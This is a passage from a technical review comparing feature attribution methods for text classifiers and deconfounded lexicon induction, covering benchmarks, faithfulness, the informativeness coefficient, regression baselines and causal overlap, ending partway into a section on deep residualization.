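# Comparing feature attribution methods for text classifiers on shared benchmarks

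## What attribution methods do and how a benchmark compares them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, usually with a probability for each label. Feature attribution methods score every word of the text by how much it mattered to that output. For example, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, ran the sentence "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie" through XLM-RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify reviews by sentiment, and the model misclassified it. With only two labels available, the model's error was to label this criticism "positive". To explain the error, we can ask which of the nine words moved the classifier towards "positive". "Masterpiece" is the likely candidate, but confirming this requires examining the model's own calculation.

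We can also ask which of these words go with praise in film reviews in general, regardless of the model. The answer depends on how reviewers write, and finding it takes many reviews with known verdicts. Researchers ask the same question about sales, votes and clicks. In *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style*, Pryzant, Sone and Basu (2018) studied how much a phrase like "free shipping!" helps an advertisement, as measured by its click-through rate, the share of an ad's appearances that end in a click. A famous brand name in a shoe ad may also go with more clicks, but those clicks would be due to the brand, so other copywriters could not get them by copying the wording. Brand is a *confound* here, a circumstance related to both the wording and the outcome.

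The two questions are easy to confuse because both answers look like a list of words with scores, but the answers can be very different. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Their attribution method gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts had the label "Atheism". The scores describe the classifier well and usefully expose a fault in it, but they are worthless as a description of how atheists write. Removing the message headers did not fix the fault, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

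Researchers usually answer the question about the classifier text by text, since a word can matter in one sentence and not in the next. To answer the question about the world, they usually want a single *lexicon*, a list of words or phrases that matter across a whole dataset. Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, define the task as picking the words in a set of texts that are related to an outcome but not to given confounds. They did this for consumer complaints, university course descriptions and product listings, and reported results for lexicons of 150 words. They built some of these lexicons from scores for single texts, by averaging each word's score over a test set and keeping the k highest-scored words, or *top-k*. The same calculation can therefore help answer either question, and researchers have to say which one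 they are asking.

### How each family of methods computes its scores

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. Let $f$ be the model's output for one label and $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the input. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$, relative to a *reference input* $x'$ that represents the absence of the words. (Many papers call $x'$ the baseline, but benchmarks also use that word for a simple method included for comparison.) A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so software has to combine the attributions for those numbers into one score per word.

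The oldest method is regression. The model is a weighted sum of word counts,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

and fitting it to the data yields the weights. The weight $w_i$ scores a word for the whole dataset, which is why regression is a common source of lexicons. The product $w_i x_i$ scores it for one text.

A neural network has no single weight per word. Its nearest equivalent is the *gradient*,

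$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word at once. Some implementations keep only its absolute value, which hides whether a word counted for the label or against it. *Gradient times input*,

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

multiplies the gradient by the input value, by analogy with $w_i x_i$.

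A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the text, and a confident classifier's output is often flat there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. *Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the text:

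$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993. In general, its scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a reference input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a reference input whose embeddings are all zeros. The integral is approximated with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

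The remaining methods, apart from attention, treat the model as a black box. *Leaving a word out*, also called occlusion, compares the output with and without the word:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i}).$$

This takes ten runs of the model for the nine-word sentence above. To run the model without a word, the experimenter can delete the word, mask it or replace it with other text.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many words at a time. It samples variants $z$ of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving variants close to the original more weight:

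$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present, $D$ is a distance between texts, such as cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted weights $w_i$ are the scores. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short enough to read.

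Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all the words and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in output when word $i$ arrives, over all the orders in which the words could arrive one by one. An exact calculation runs through every subset of the words. Nine words have 512 subsets; a review of 774 words has about $10^{233}$. SHAP, the best-known family of software for the purpose, therefore approximates. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of subsets much as LIME does, but gives a subset of size $s$ the weight

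$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With nine words, a subset of one or eight words gets 35 times the weight of a subset of four or five. Sarpong and Commey explain that the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values when the fit uses these weights and includes every subset.

*Attention weights* are numbers that some networks compute in the course of making a prediction. In the version that Pryzant and colleagues used for their lexicons, the network has a hidden state $h_i$ for each position in the text, turns it into a relevance number $l_i$, and rescales these numbers so that they sum to one:

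$$a_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}.$$

The network then bases its prediction on the average of the hidden states, weighted by $a_i$. Reading the weights requires no extra computation. However, the weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against a label. Each hidden state also contains information from other words.

| Method | What it needs | Work for one text of $n$ words |
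|---|---|---|
| Regression weights | A linear model fitted to the data | None beyond the fitting |
| Gradient; gradient times input | Access to gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Access to gradients, a reference input | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Leaving a word out | A way of removing words | $n + 1$ runs of the model |
| LIME | A way of removing words, a distance between texts | One run per sampled variant, often thousands |
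| Shapley values (SHAP) | A way of removing words or a reference input | $2^n$ runs if exact, one per sampled subset in KernelSHAP |
| Attention weights | A model that has attention, and access to it | One forward pass |

For a linear model, most of these formulas give the same result, $w_i x_i$. The gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, as does integrated gradients from a reference input of zeros. Removing word $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$ whatever other words are present, so leaving it out and averaging over all orders also give $w_i x_i$. The formulas can give different results when the output flattens or when the effect of one word depends on another, as "masterpiece" depends on "how not to".

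### The parts of a benchmark

Modern classifiers are far from linear, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that attribution methods tend to give inconsistent scores for the same text and model. A benchmark ranks these methods under the same conditions. It consists of a dataset, a trained model, the attribution methods under comparison, one or more baselines, and a score.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that many later ones resemble. It has seven datasets, ranging from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to medical articles averaging 4,761. In each, people have marked *rationales*, the passages that support the correct label. For film reviews, the model combines BERT, a pretrained language model, with a smaller network that has an attention layer. It classifies the reviews almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy)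 of 0.970. *ERASER* compares the gradient, attention weights and LIME with a baseline that assigns random scores to the words, averaged over ten runs. All are applied to the same model, so differences in the results cannot come from one classifier being better than another.

The score that DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of a classifier's original label falls when the tokens with the highest attribution scores are deleted. For example, LIME gives a score to each token in a review of average length, 774 tokens. The experimenter deletes the top 1%, about eight tokens, runs the classifier on the remaining text and records the drop in probability. The experimenter repeats this with the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then averages the drops, first for the review and then over the test set. LIME scores 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores, 0.129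 for attention and 0.142 for the gradient.

Another score uses the same sorted list but doesn't require running the classifier again. It measures how near the top of the list the human-marked words are, using the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With the same reviews, classifier and attributions, attention now comes first with 0.417 and LIME comes last of the three with 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random attributions.

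Newer benchmarks are larger. The one by Dhaini and colleagues has eight methods, three datasets and nine scores. In their trial on film reviews, SHAP led on all three scores for agreement with human rationales, and integrated gradients led on both scores for concentrating importance on a few words. Four other scores test faithfulness by removing words. In their table of results, the plain gradient led on the two that remove words only partially, and DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, and LIME led on one each of the other two. This conflicts with their text, which names DeepLIFT as the most faithful method overall, particularly on the two partial-removal scores. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, also varied the model, running six methods on five networks of increasing size and two sentiment datasets.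 LIME did best on several of their scores, but attention was the most stable under small changes to the text. In all of these studies, the best method depends on the score used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the disagreement about scores comes from the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked the field to take more seriously in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attribution can have either without the other. Suppose that XLM-RoBERTa labelled the sentence about the movie as praise because of "masterpiece". A faithful attribution would give that word the highest score. Most readers would mark "how not to make a movie" as the evidence, and an attribution that agreed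 with them would be plausible but unfaithful, because it would explain a negative label that the classifier did not give.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

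Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Measuring whether people work better with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

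Both terms apply to the question about the classifier. A lexicon meant to describe what makes people click has to be right about people, and an attribution that is faithful to a model may not be. If the model relied on brand names, a perfectly faithful attribution will return them, whether or not they make people click.

### Four standards for a ranking

Social scientists and advertisers who want a lexicon can rank methods by how much the chosen words improve a prediction of the outcome that already accounts for the confounds. Pryzant and colleagues call this gain the informativeness coefficient. Developers of attribution methods, and researchers who audit classifiers, remove words according to their scores and measure the change in the model's output. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) ranks its own new method first on this standard, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document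 Classification* (2026) uses it to examine whether making a classifier less biased changes how faithful its explanations are. Those who build explanations for people to read, and benchmark designers such as DeYoung and colleagues, compare the highest-scored words with the rationales that people have marked. Researchers who debug models plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks the cue near the top. Sarpong and Commey value this procedure because it provides a known answer about the model, which a human rationale cannot.

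## Scoring word lists by what they predict beyond confounds

Pryzant and colleagues designed the informativeness coefficient so that a word that only names the brand scores zero, because the name adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome that already includes the brand. The rule also covers less obvious cases, such as "luxury" and "bargain" in a product description. Both words may go with higher sales, but they also reveal the price, which itself affects sales. Pryzant and colleagues note in their study of advertisements that actors' names are the strongest predictors of box-office success in film reviews, but a film's marketers cannot change the cast.

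The standard scores a lexicon by whether it helps to predict recorded outcomes, such as course enrolments or vitamin tablet sales, so researchers don't need to know in advance which words persuade people. They can use it to compare lexicons from any source, including a regression, a neural network or a copywriter's experience.

### The informativeness coefficient

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $T$ the text, $C$ the confounds, $L$ a lexicon, and $L(T)$ the words of the text that are in the lexicon. Pryzant and colleagues define the informativeness coefficient as

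$$I(L) = E\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid L(T), C]\,\big|\,C\big)\Big].$$

The innermost term, $E[Y \mid L(T), C]$, is the best possible prediction of the outcome from the confounds and the lexicon words. When the confounds are fixed, for example among one brand's ads, this prediction still varies because the ads contain different lexicon words, and the variance measures how much. The outer expectation averages this variance over the brands. If the lexicon consists of brand names, and each name appears in every ad for its brand and in no others, the prediction doesn't vary within a brand, so $I(L) = 0$.

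There is an equivalent formula that is easier to estimate. By the law of total variance, the variance of the outcome within a brand is the part that the lexicon words explain plus the part they leave unexplained. Rearranging gives

$$I(L) = E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid C])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid C, L(T)])^2\big],$$

which is the squared error of predicting $Y$ from the confounds alone, minus the squared error of predicting it from the confounds and the lexicon words. The difference cannot be negative, because extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse. Both 2018 papers print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the coefficient negative for every informative lexicon. The formulas that Pryzant and colleagues give for their experiments on complaints, courses and products have the correct order.

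The best possible predictions are unknown, so Pryzant and colleagues substitute fitted models:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the confounds.
2. Run the method under comparison to obtain a lexicon of $k$ words.
3. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the confounds and the lexicon words.
4. On test data, subtract the error of the model with the words from the error of the model without them.

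For sales and enrolments, the error is the mean squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company answered a complaint within 15 days, it is the cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. With cross-entropy, the difference estimates a related quantity, the information the words carry about the outcome once the confounds are known. With fitted models, the difference can also be negative, because useless words give the larger model more opportunity to overfit. To average out random variation, Pryzant and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 random divisions of each dataset and counted how often each method came first.

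Scores are comparable only between lexicons of equal size. Adding a word to $L$ never lowers $I(L)$, so the complete vocabulary always has the highest score, and a list of 500 words has an advantage over a list of 50 from its size alone. Pryzant and colleagues tried lists of 50, 150, 250 and 500 words and observed similar behaviour at each size. Even at a fixed size, the $k$ words with the highest individual scores may not make the best list. If "free" and "shipping" always occur together, the second one added contributes nothing.

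The coefficient has two weaknesses, and the 2018 papers add a measure for each. One is that a brand name in the lexicon takes up a place but does not otherwise lower the coefficient. Pryzant and colleagues therefore also report the average association between the lexicon's words and the confounds, where lower is better. They use Cramér's V for categories such as the seller and a correlation coefficient for quantities such as the price.

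The other is direction: $I(L)$ is the same whether the words raise the outcome or lower it. The study of advertisements needed separate lists for high and low click-through rates, so Pryzant and colleagues multiplied the coefficient by the lexicon's average log-odds,

$$I'(L, x) = I(L) \cdot \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{v \in L} \log\frac{p_{xv}}{1 - p_{xv}},$$

where $p_{xv}$ is the share of ads containing the word $v$ that have the outcome $x$. The log-odds are a raw association, so in principle they let the brand back in. The design of the dataset limits the damage. Pryzant and colleagues matched each high-performing ad with a low-performing one that had the same landing page and the same targeting. A brand name that appears in both ads of every pair has log-odds of zero.

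### The baselines

Social scientists were making lexicons long before 2018, and Pryzant and colleagues took their baselines from commonly used tools. Four of the baselines are regressions.

*Plain regression* (R) predicts the outcome from the words alone and keeps the words with the largest weights. *Regression with confound features* (RC) adds the confounds to the same model, for example as one variable per brand, but still selects only words. *Residualized regression* (RR) first predicts the outcome from the confounds, then uses the words to predict the difference between the actual outcome and that prediction.

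*Mixed-effects regression* (M) puts words and confounds into one model, as RC does, but treats brand effects as random draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a brand with few ads towards the average, which is useful when a confound has many categories, such as the 227 subjects in the course descriptions or the 207 sellers in the product listings. The pull weakens as the number of texts per category grows, and the word weights approach those of RC. With few texts per category, the word weights pick up some of the confound's effect.

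The remaining baselines measure association one word at a time and ignore the confounds altogether. The *log-odds ratio* compares the odds of the outcome in texts with the word and texts without it,

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of texts with the word that have the outcome, and $p_0$ is the same share among texts without the word. It takes no account of how common the word is, so a word that occurs in five texts can top the list by chance. *Mutual information*,

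$$\sum_{w,\,y} p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)},$$

measures how much the presence or absence of the word reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It gives rare words little credit, and like $I(L)$ it has no direction. Pryzant and colleagues also tested each of these two measures in combination with regression.

### The weight each regression gives a word

How well R, RC and RR handle a confound is a matter of algebra. Take one word, with $W = 1$ if the ad contains it and $W = 0$ if not, and one confound, with $C = 1$ for brand A and $C = 0$ for brand B. Suppose that

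$$Y = a + bW + cC + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is the word's true effect, $c$ is the brand's effect, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either. Let $r$ be the correlation between $W$ and $C$, and let the two have the same variance.

R fits $Y$ to $W$ alone. Its weight is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = b + cr,$$

so the word receives its own effect plus a share of the brand's effect that grows with the correlation.

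RC fits $W$ and $C$ together. Its weight for the word depends only on $\tilde W$, the part of $W$ that remains after subtracting its best linear prediction from $C$. The variance of $\tilde W$ is $(1 - r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$, and the weight is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \tilde W)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde W)} = b.$$

RR begins by subtracting from $Y$ its best prediction from $C$. This removes the brand's effect $cC$, but it also removes the part of $bW$ that is predictable from the brand, and leaves $\tilde Y = b\tilde W + \varepsilon$. The second stage then fits $\tilde Y$ to the original $W$:

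$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde Y, W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = b\,(1 - r^2).$$

The weight is too small because RR removes the confound from the outcome but not from the text. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, fitting $\tilde Y$ to $\tilde W$ would give $b$, the same weight as RC. *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) compares residualization to this theorem.

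### Two words and a brand name

An invented example shows how much the methods can differ. Half of the ads are for brand A and half for brand B, and being for brand A adds 0.5 to an ad's click probability. The word "official" appears in 80% of brand A's ads and 20% of brand B's, and adds 0.10 to the probability. The word "simple" appears in half of each brand's ads, independently of "official", and adds 0.09. Brand A's name appears in all of brand A's ads and none of brand B's, and adds nothing. An ad for brand B with neither "official" nor "simple" has a click probability of 0.10. This baseline affects only the log-odds ratio and mutual information.

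The correlation between "official" and the brand is 0.6, so $r^2 = 0.36$. R gives "official" a weight of $0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.40$, RC gives it 0.10, and RR gives it $0.10 \times 0.64 = 0.064$. "Simple" is uncorrelated with the brand, so all three regressions give it 0.09. The table scores each word separately.

| Score | "official" | "simple" | Brand A's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
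| R | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| RC | 0.10 | 0.09 | No unique answer |
| RR | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Log-odds ratio | 1.72 | 0.37 | 2.59 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.169 |
| $I(L)$ | 0.0016 | 0.0020 | 0 |

R, the log-odds ratio and mutual information all rank the brand name first, which is the error the standard is meant to catch. Running R on all three words at once does not fix this. The brand name then stands in for the missing confound variable, so "official" gets its correct weight of 0.10, but the name gets 0.50 and still ranks first. RC cannot score the name because it is identical to the brand variable, so the model fits the data equally well however it divides the weight between them.

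The order of "official" and "simple" is less expected. RC recovers both true effects and ranks "official" first, yet the benchmark scores "simple" higher. For a single word, the informativeness coefficient works out as

$$I = b^2\,(1 - r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(W).$$

Here $(1 - r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$ is the variance of the word within a brand. It is 0.16 for "official" and 0.25 for "simple", so the coefficients are $0.01 \times 0.16 = 0.0016$ and $0.0081 \times 0.25 = 0.0020$. The brand already predicts fairly well whether an ad contains "official", so that word explains less of the remaining differences in clicks than "simple" does, even though each use of it has a larger effect.

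RC's weights and the coefficient serve different purposes. A copywriter with room for one more word should choose "official", which has the larger effect, while a researcher looking for the word that accounts for more of the existing differences among ads for the same brand should choose "simple". The coefficient also favours common words for the same reason. A word that appears in 5% of each brand's ads and adds 0.20 has a coefficient of 0.0019, slightly below that of "simple", although its effect is more than twice as large. The coefficient also favours punctuation marks, which several methods selected in the complaints data, probably because they indicate the length of the complaint.

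One reason to discount words that vary little within a brand is that the data contain less evidence about them. With 10,000 ads, the standard error of RC's weight is about 0.010 for "official" and 0.008 for "simple". Dividing each weight by its standard error gives $t$-statistics of about 9.8 and 11.1, and their squares are in the same proportion as the two values of $I(L)$. For single words, then, ranking by the informativeness coefficient amounts to ranking RC's weights by how clearly they differ from zero. An analyst could match the benchmark's order by sorting RC's output by $t$-statistic, without changing the model. A poor score for RC may therefore come from sorting words by their raw weights rather than from a failure to control for the brand.

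RR agrees with the benchmark in this example only because its error, like the benchmark's discount, lowers the scores of words correlated with the brand. When words have equal variance, the coefficient ranks them by $b\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, while RR ranks them by $b(1 - r^2)$, which penalizes that correlation more heavily. If "official" added 0.12 instead of 0.10, its coefficient would be 0.0023 and the benchmark would rank it first. RR would give it 0.077 and still rank "simple" higher.

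### Criticism of residuals as outcomes

Researchers in several fields have criticized the two-stage procedure, mostly without reference to text. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, examined it in accounting and finance, where it is common. They show that it typically produces biased coefficients and standard errors, and that the size of the bias depends on the correlations among the explanatory variables. They found significant bias in many of the four settings they examined. They later compared two-step and one-step estimation in *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables*, and supplied code and sample data that illustrate the bias.

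Geneticists use the procedure to relate gene variants to traits after adjusting for covariates. In *Bias due to two-stage residual-outcome regression analysis in genetic association studies*, Demissie and Cupples (2011) expect it to do as well as multiple regression in many such studies, because gene variants often have little correlation with the covariates. They warn that when the correlation is high, the results differ considerably and may mislead. Words are usually highly correlated with the covariates, since what an ad is for strongly influences what it says.

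*On the misuse of residuals in ecology* found the practice in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999. The statistician Scott Maxwell had objected to it much earlier. According to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, he showed that the test that follows is too conservative when the residuals come from one regression over the whole sample. RR computes its residuals this way, and the factor $1 - r^2$ reflects the same conservatism.

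Chen and colleagues also report false positives, which may be harder to tolerate in a ranking than weights that are merely too small. One can arise in the ad example if we add a word, "premium", that is as typical of brand A as "official" is, appears independently of "official" within each brand, and has no effect on clicks. With both words in the second stage, RR gives "official" a weight of 0.074 and "premium" a weight of −0.026. The first stage removed the brand's effect from the clicks, but both words are still correlated with the brand, and the regression compensates by giving "premium" a negative weight. A copywriter who read the output would conclude that "premium" drives customers away. RC gives "premium" a weight of zero on the same data.

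Pryzant and colleagues cite a different critique, *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* (Wurm and Fisicaro, 2014), when they describe the weaknesses of regression baselines when text and confounds overlap. That paper is about residualized *predictors*. Psychologists who study reading often have two correlated predictors, and some replace one with the part of it that the other cannot predict, hoping for a purer measure of its effect.

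Wurm and Fisicaro tested this on the times ten people took to read seven sentences. The predictors were the number of words and the number of new arguments in each sentence, which had a correlation of 0.70. With both in the model, each additional word added 0.317 seconds and each new argument added 0.664. Replacing the word count with its residual changed neither the 0.317 estimate nor its standard error, but it raised the weight for new arguments to 1.512, the value it has in a model without the word count.

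In the notation above, replacing $W$ with $\tilde W$ but leaving the outcome unchanged gives the word a weight of $b$, which is correct but no improvement on RC. The critique therefore does not apply to RR, which residualizes the outcome, and it does not count against RC either. Wurm and Fisicaro argue that correlated predictors are not necessarily a problem, and they recommend a single regression on all the original variables, which is what RC does. High correlation does make RC less precise, since the standard error grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$.

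### When the coefficient measures a causal effect

Words can predict clicks beyond what the brand predicts without causing them. Pryzant and colleagues give conditions under which $I(L)$ equals the variation in the outcome that the text causes. They imagine that every ad has a potential outcome $Y(t)$ for each text $t$ it could have carried, but the data contain only one of these outcomes for each ad.

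One condition is that there are no unmeasured confounds, meaning that among ads with the same values of $C$, which text an ad received must be unrelated to its potential outcomes. None of the datasets guarantees this. The product listings do not record the type of product, so Pryzant and colleagues rely on sellers' tendency to specialize. In the advertisement study, the names of popular items often scored highly. Pryzant and colleagues explain that they controlled for the brand but not for what the ad was selling, and did not model other influences on clicks, such as the ad's position on the page.

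Another condition is constant effects, meaning that, given the confounds, changing one text into another must always change the outcome by the same amount. In Pryzant and colleagues' example, replacing "homework" with "eating" in a course description must have the same impact on enrolment every time. This condition often fails in real sentences because a word's effect depends on its neighbours.

The result also concerns the full text, with $L(T) = T$. A lexicon of 150 words leaves out most of the text, and the omitted words can also be confounds. If ads that contain "simple" also tend to mention a discount, and "discount" is not in the lexicon, the effect of the lower price is attributed to "simple". The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with an online forum. To find out whether second-person pronouns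 cause readers to report a post as offensive, a researcher must account for all other properties of the post that correlate with such pronouns, including its politeness.

A third condition is overlap, also called positivity. For a single word, Feder and colleagues' definition amounts to

$$0 < \Pr(W = 1 \mid C = c) < 1 \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Every brand must have some ads with the word and some without it. The brand name in the example fails this condition because every ad for brand A includes it. Its coefficient of zero therefore reflects only a lack of evidence about its effect. The name might well attract clicks that an ad for the same shoes without it would lose.

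### The overlap problem and two replies

Each additional confound makes overlap harder to achieve. For the course descriptions, Pryzant and colleagues controlled for subject (227 categories), level (26), requirements satisfied (7), type of final examination (3), days of meeting (26) and starting time. Even without starting time, these categories allow more than three million combinations. The dataset has 141,753 course offerings, so most combinations contain no course, let alone both one with a given word and one without it. A regression still produces an estimate, but the estimate depends on the assumption that effects in one combination carry over to others.

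Controlling for the rest of the text makes the problem worse, because isolating the effect of "simple" would require pairs of ads that differ only in that word, and such pairs hardly exist. Feder and colleagues conclude that overlap is unlikely to hold when the confound is high-dimensional text. Condensing the text into a few numbers may not solve this. In their forum example, a post may contain phrases that almost perfectly reveal which gender icon its author chose. If the summary retains those phrases, there are no comparable posts with the other icon.

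In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) respond by asking a narrower question. They study one yes-or-no property of a text, such as whether a complaint is polite, instead of thousands of words. They want to know the effect of telling the writer to be polite. Their theorem assumes that the text contains all the confounding information, that readers perceive the property as the writer intended it, and that there is overlap. The overlap need only hold with respect to $\tilde Z$, the other information that readers take from the text and use in their response. Two complaints with different wording can therefore be comparable, provided that they give the reader the same impression in other respects.

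Politeness is not recorded, so an analyst has to infer it with a classifier or a word list, which will mislabel some texts. Pryzant and colleagues prove that, after adjustment for $\tilde Z$, these errors shrink the estimated effect towards zero but do not reverse its sign, provided that the classifier is better than chance and that politeness either helps in all texts or hurts in all texts.

The method was tested on 17,000 Amazon music reviews with simulated product clicks, so the true effect of a positive review was known. In one setting, a positive review raised the probability of a click by 9.9 percentage points. A simple comparison of positive and negative reviews gave an estimate of 6.8. The full method, which improves the labels and adjusts for the text with a language model, gave 9.4. In a deliberately difficult setting, the true effect was −15.0. Adjusting for product type but not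 for the text gave +6.3, which has the wrong sign. The full method gave 0.5, with a standard error of 1.3, which avoids a confident error but misses a large effect. All the methods became unreliable when the labels were less than about 80% accurate.

This reply makes the overlap condition easier to meet but does not guarantee it, and Pryzant and colleagues list violations of overlap as a problem for future work. It also addresses a different question, because the analyst has to name the property beforehand, whereas lexicon methods are supposed to find which words matter.

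In a later reply, *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) distinguish between overlap that is really absent and overlap that only appears absent because the analyst adjusts for too much text. They demonstrate the second case with a simulation in which a single hidden confound influences who receives a treatment, but every unit has a reasonable chance of receiving it or not. The analyst sees only many sparse stand-ins for the confound, much like the words of a document. As the number of stand-ins grows, the estimated probabilities of treatment drift closer to 0 and 1. Common estimators weight each unit by the inverse of this probability, so a unit with an estimated probability of 0.03 counts about 33 times, and a few such units can dominate the result.

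Their remedy is to adjust for a small selection of words. A network learns which words to keep while it predicts the treatment and the outcome from them. Training penalises long selections and statistical dependence between the errors of the two predictions, which would suggest that the selection has left out a confound. Under their assumptions, dependent errors prove that the selection is insufficient, but it may still be insufficient when the errors are independent.

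Zhang and Cai tested the method on the notes of intensive-care patients with sepsis, using simulated treatments and outcomes. With their method, 11% of estimated probabilities fell outside the range from 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 31% for CausalBERT, an earlier method that uses the whole text. The average error of the inverse-weighted estimate fell from 1.39 to 0.70. Another method, DIVA, had only 1.5% of its probabilities outside the range but a larger average error than theirs, 0.94, so good overlap is not enough to make an estimate accurate. In a study of real treatments, which combined notes with structured records, selecting words reduced the share of extreme probabilities from 24% to zero. The true effect there is unknown, so the study cannot confirm that the estimate became more accurate.

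In Zhang and Cai's work, the text is the confound rather than the cause under study, but the idea partly transfers to lexicons. An analyst estimating the effect of "simple" could adjust for the few other words that matter rather than the entire ad. This would not help with brand A's name, where overlap really is absent. Estimating the name's effect would take new data, such as an experiment that randomly assigns versions of brand A's ads with and without the name. Feder and colleagues point out that random assignment ensures overlap by design but may be impractical when the treatment is a text.

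## Neural methods that control for confounds, and how they compare

The regressions RC and RR give each word the same effect regardless of the other words in the text. A neural network can take context into account, but a network trained only to predict clicks will use the brand like any other clue. In the first of their 2018 studies, Pryzant and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid this. *Deep residualization* supplies the confounds to the network, so that the text is needed only to explain the variation that the confounds don't. The *adversarial selector* trains the network to encode the text in a form that predicts the outcome but not the confounds.

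### Deep residualization

Deep residualization joins three small networks and trains them together:

1. A confound network predicts the outcome from the confounds alone. Call this preliminary prediction $\hat Y'$.
2. A text encoder turns the text into a short list of numbers, $e$.
3. An output network takes $\hat Y'$ and $e$ and makes the final prediction, $\hat Y$.
4. Training reduces the errors of both predictions. Errors in $\hat Y$ adjust all three networks, while errors in $\hat Y'$ adjust only the confound network.

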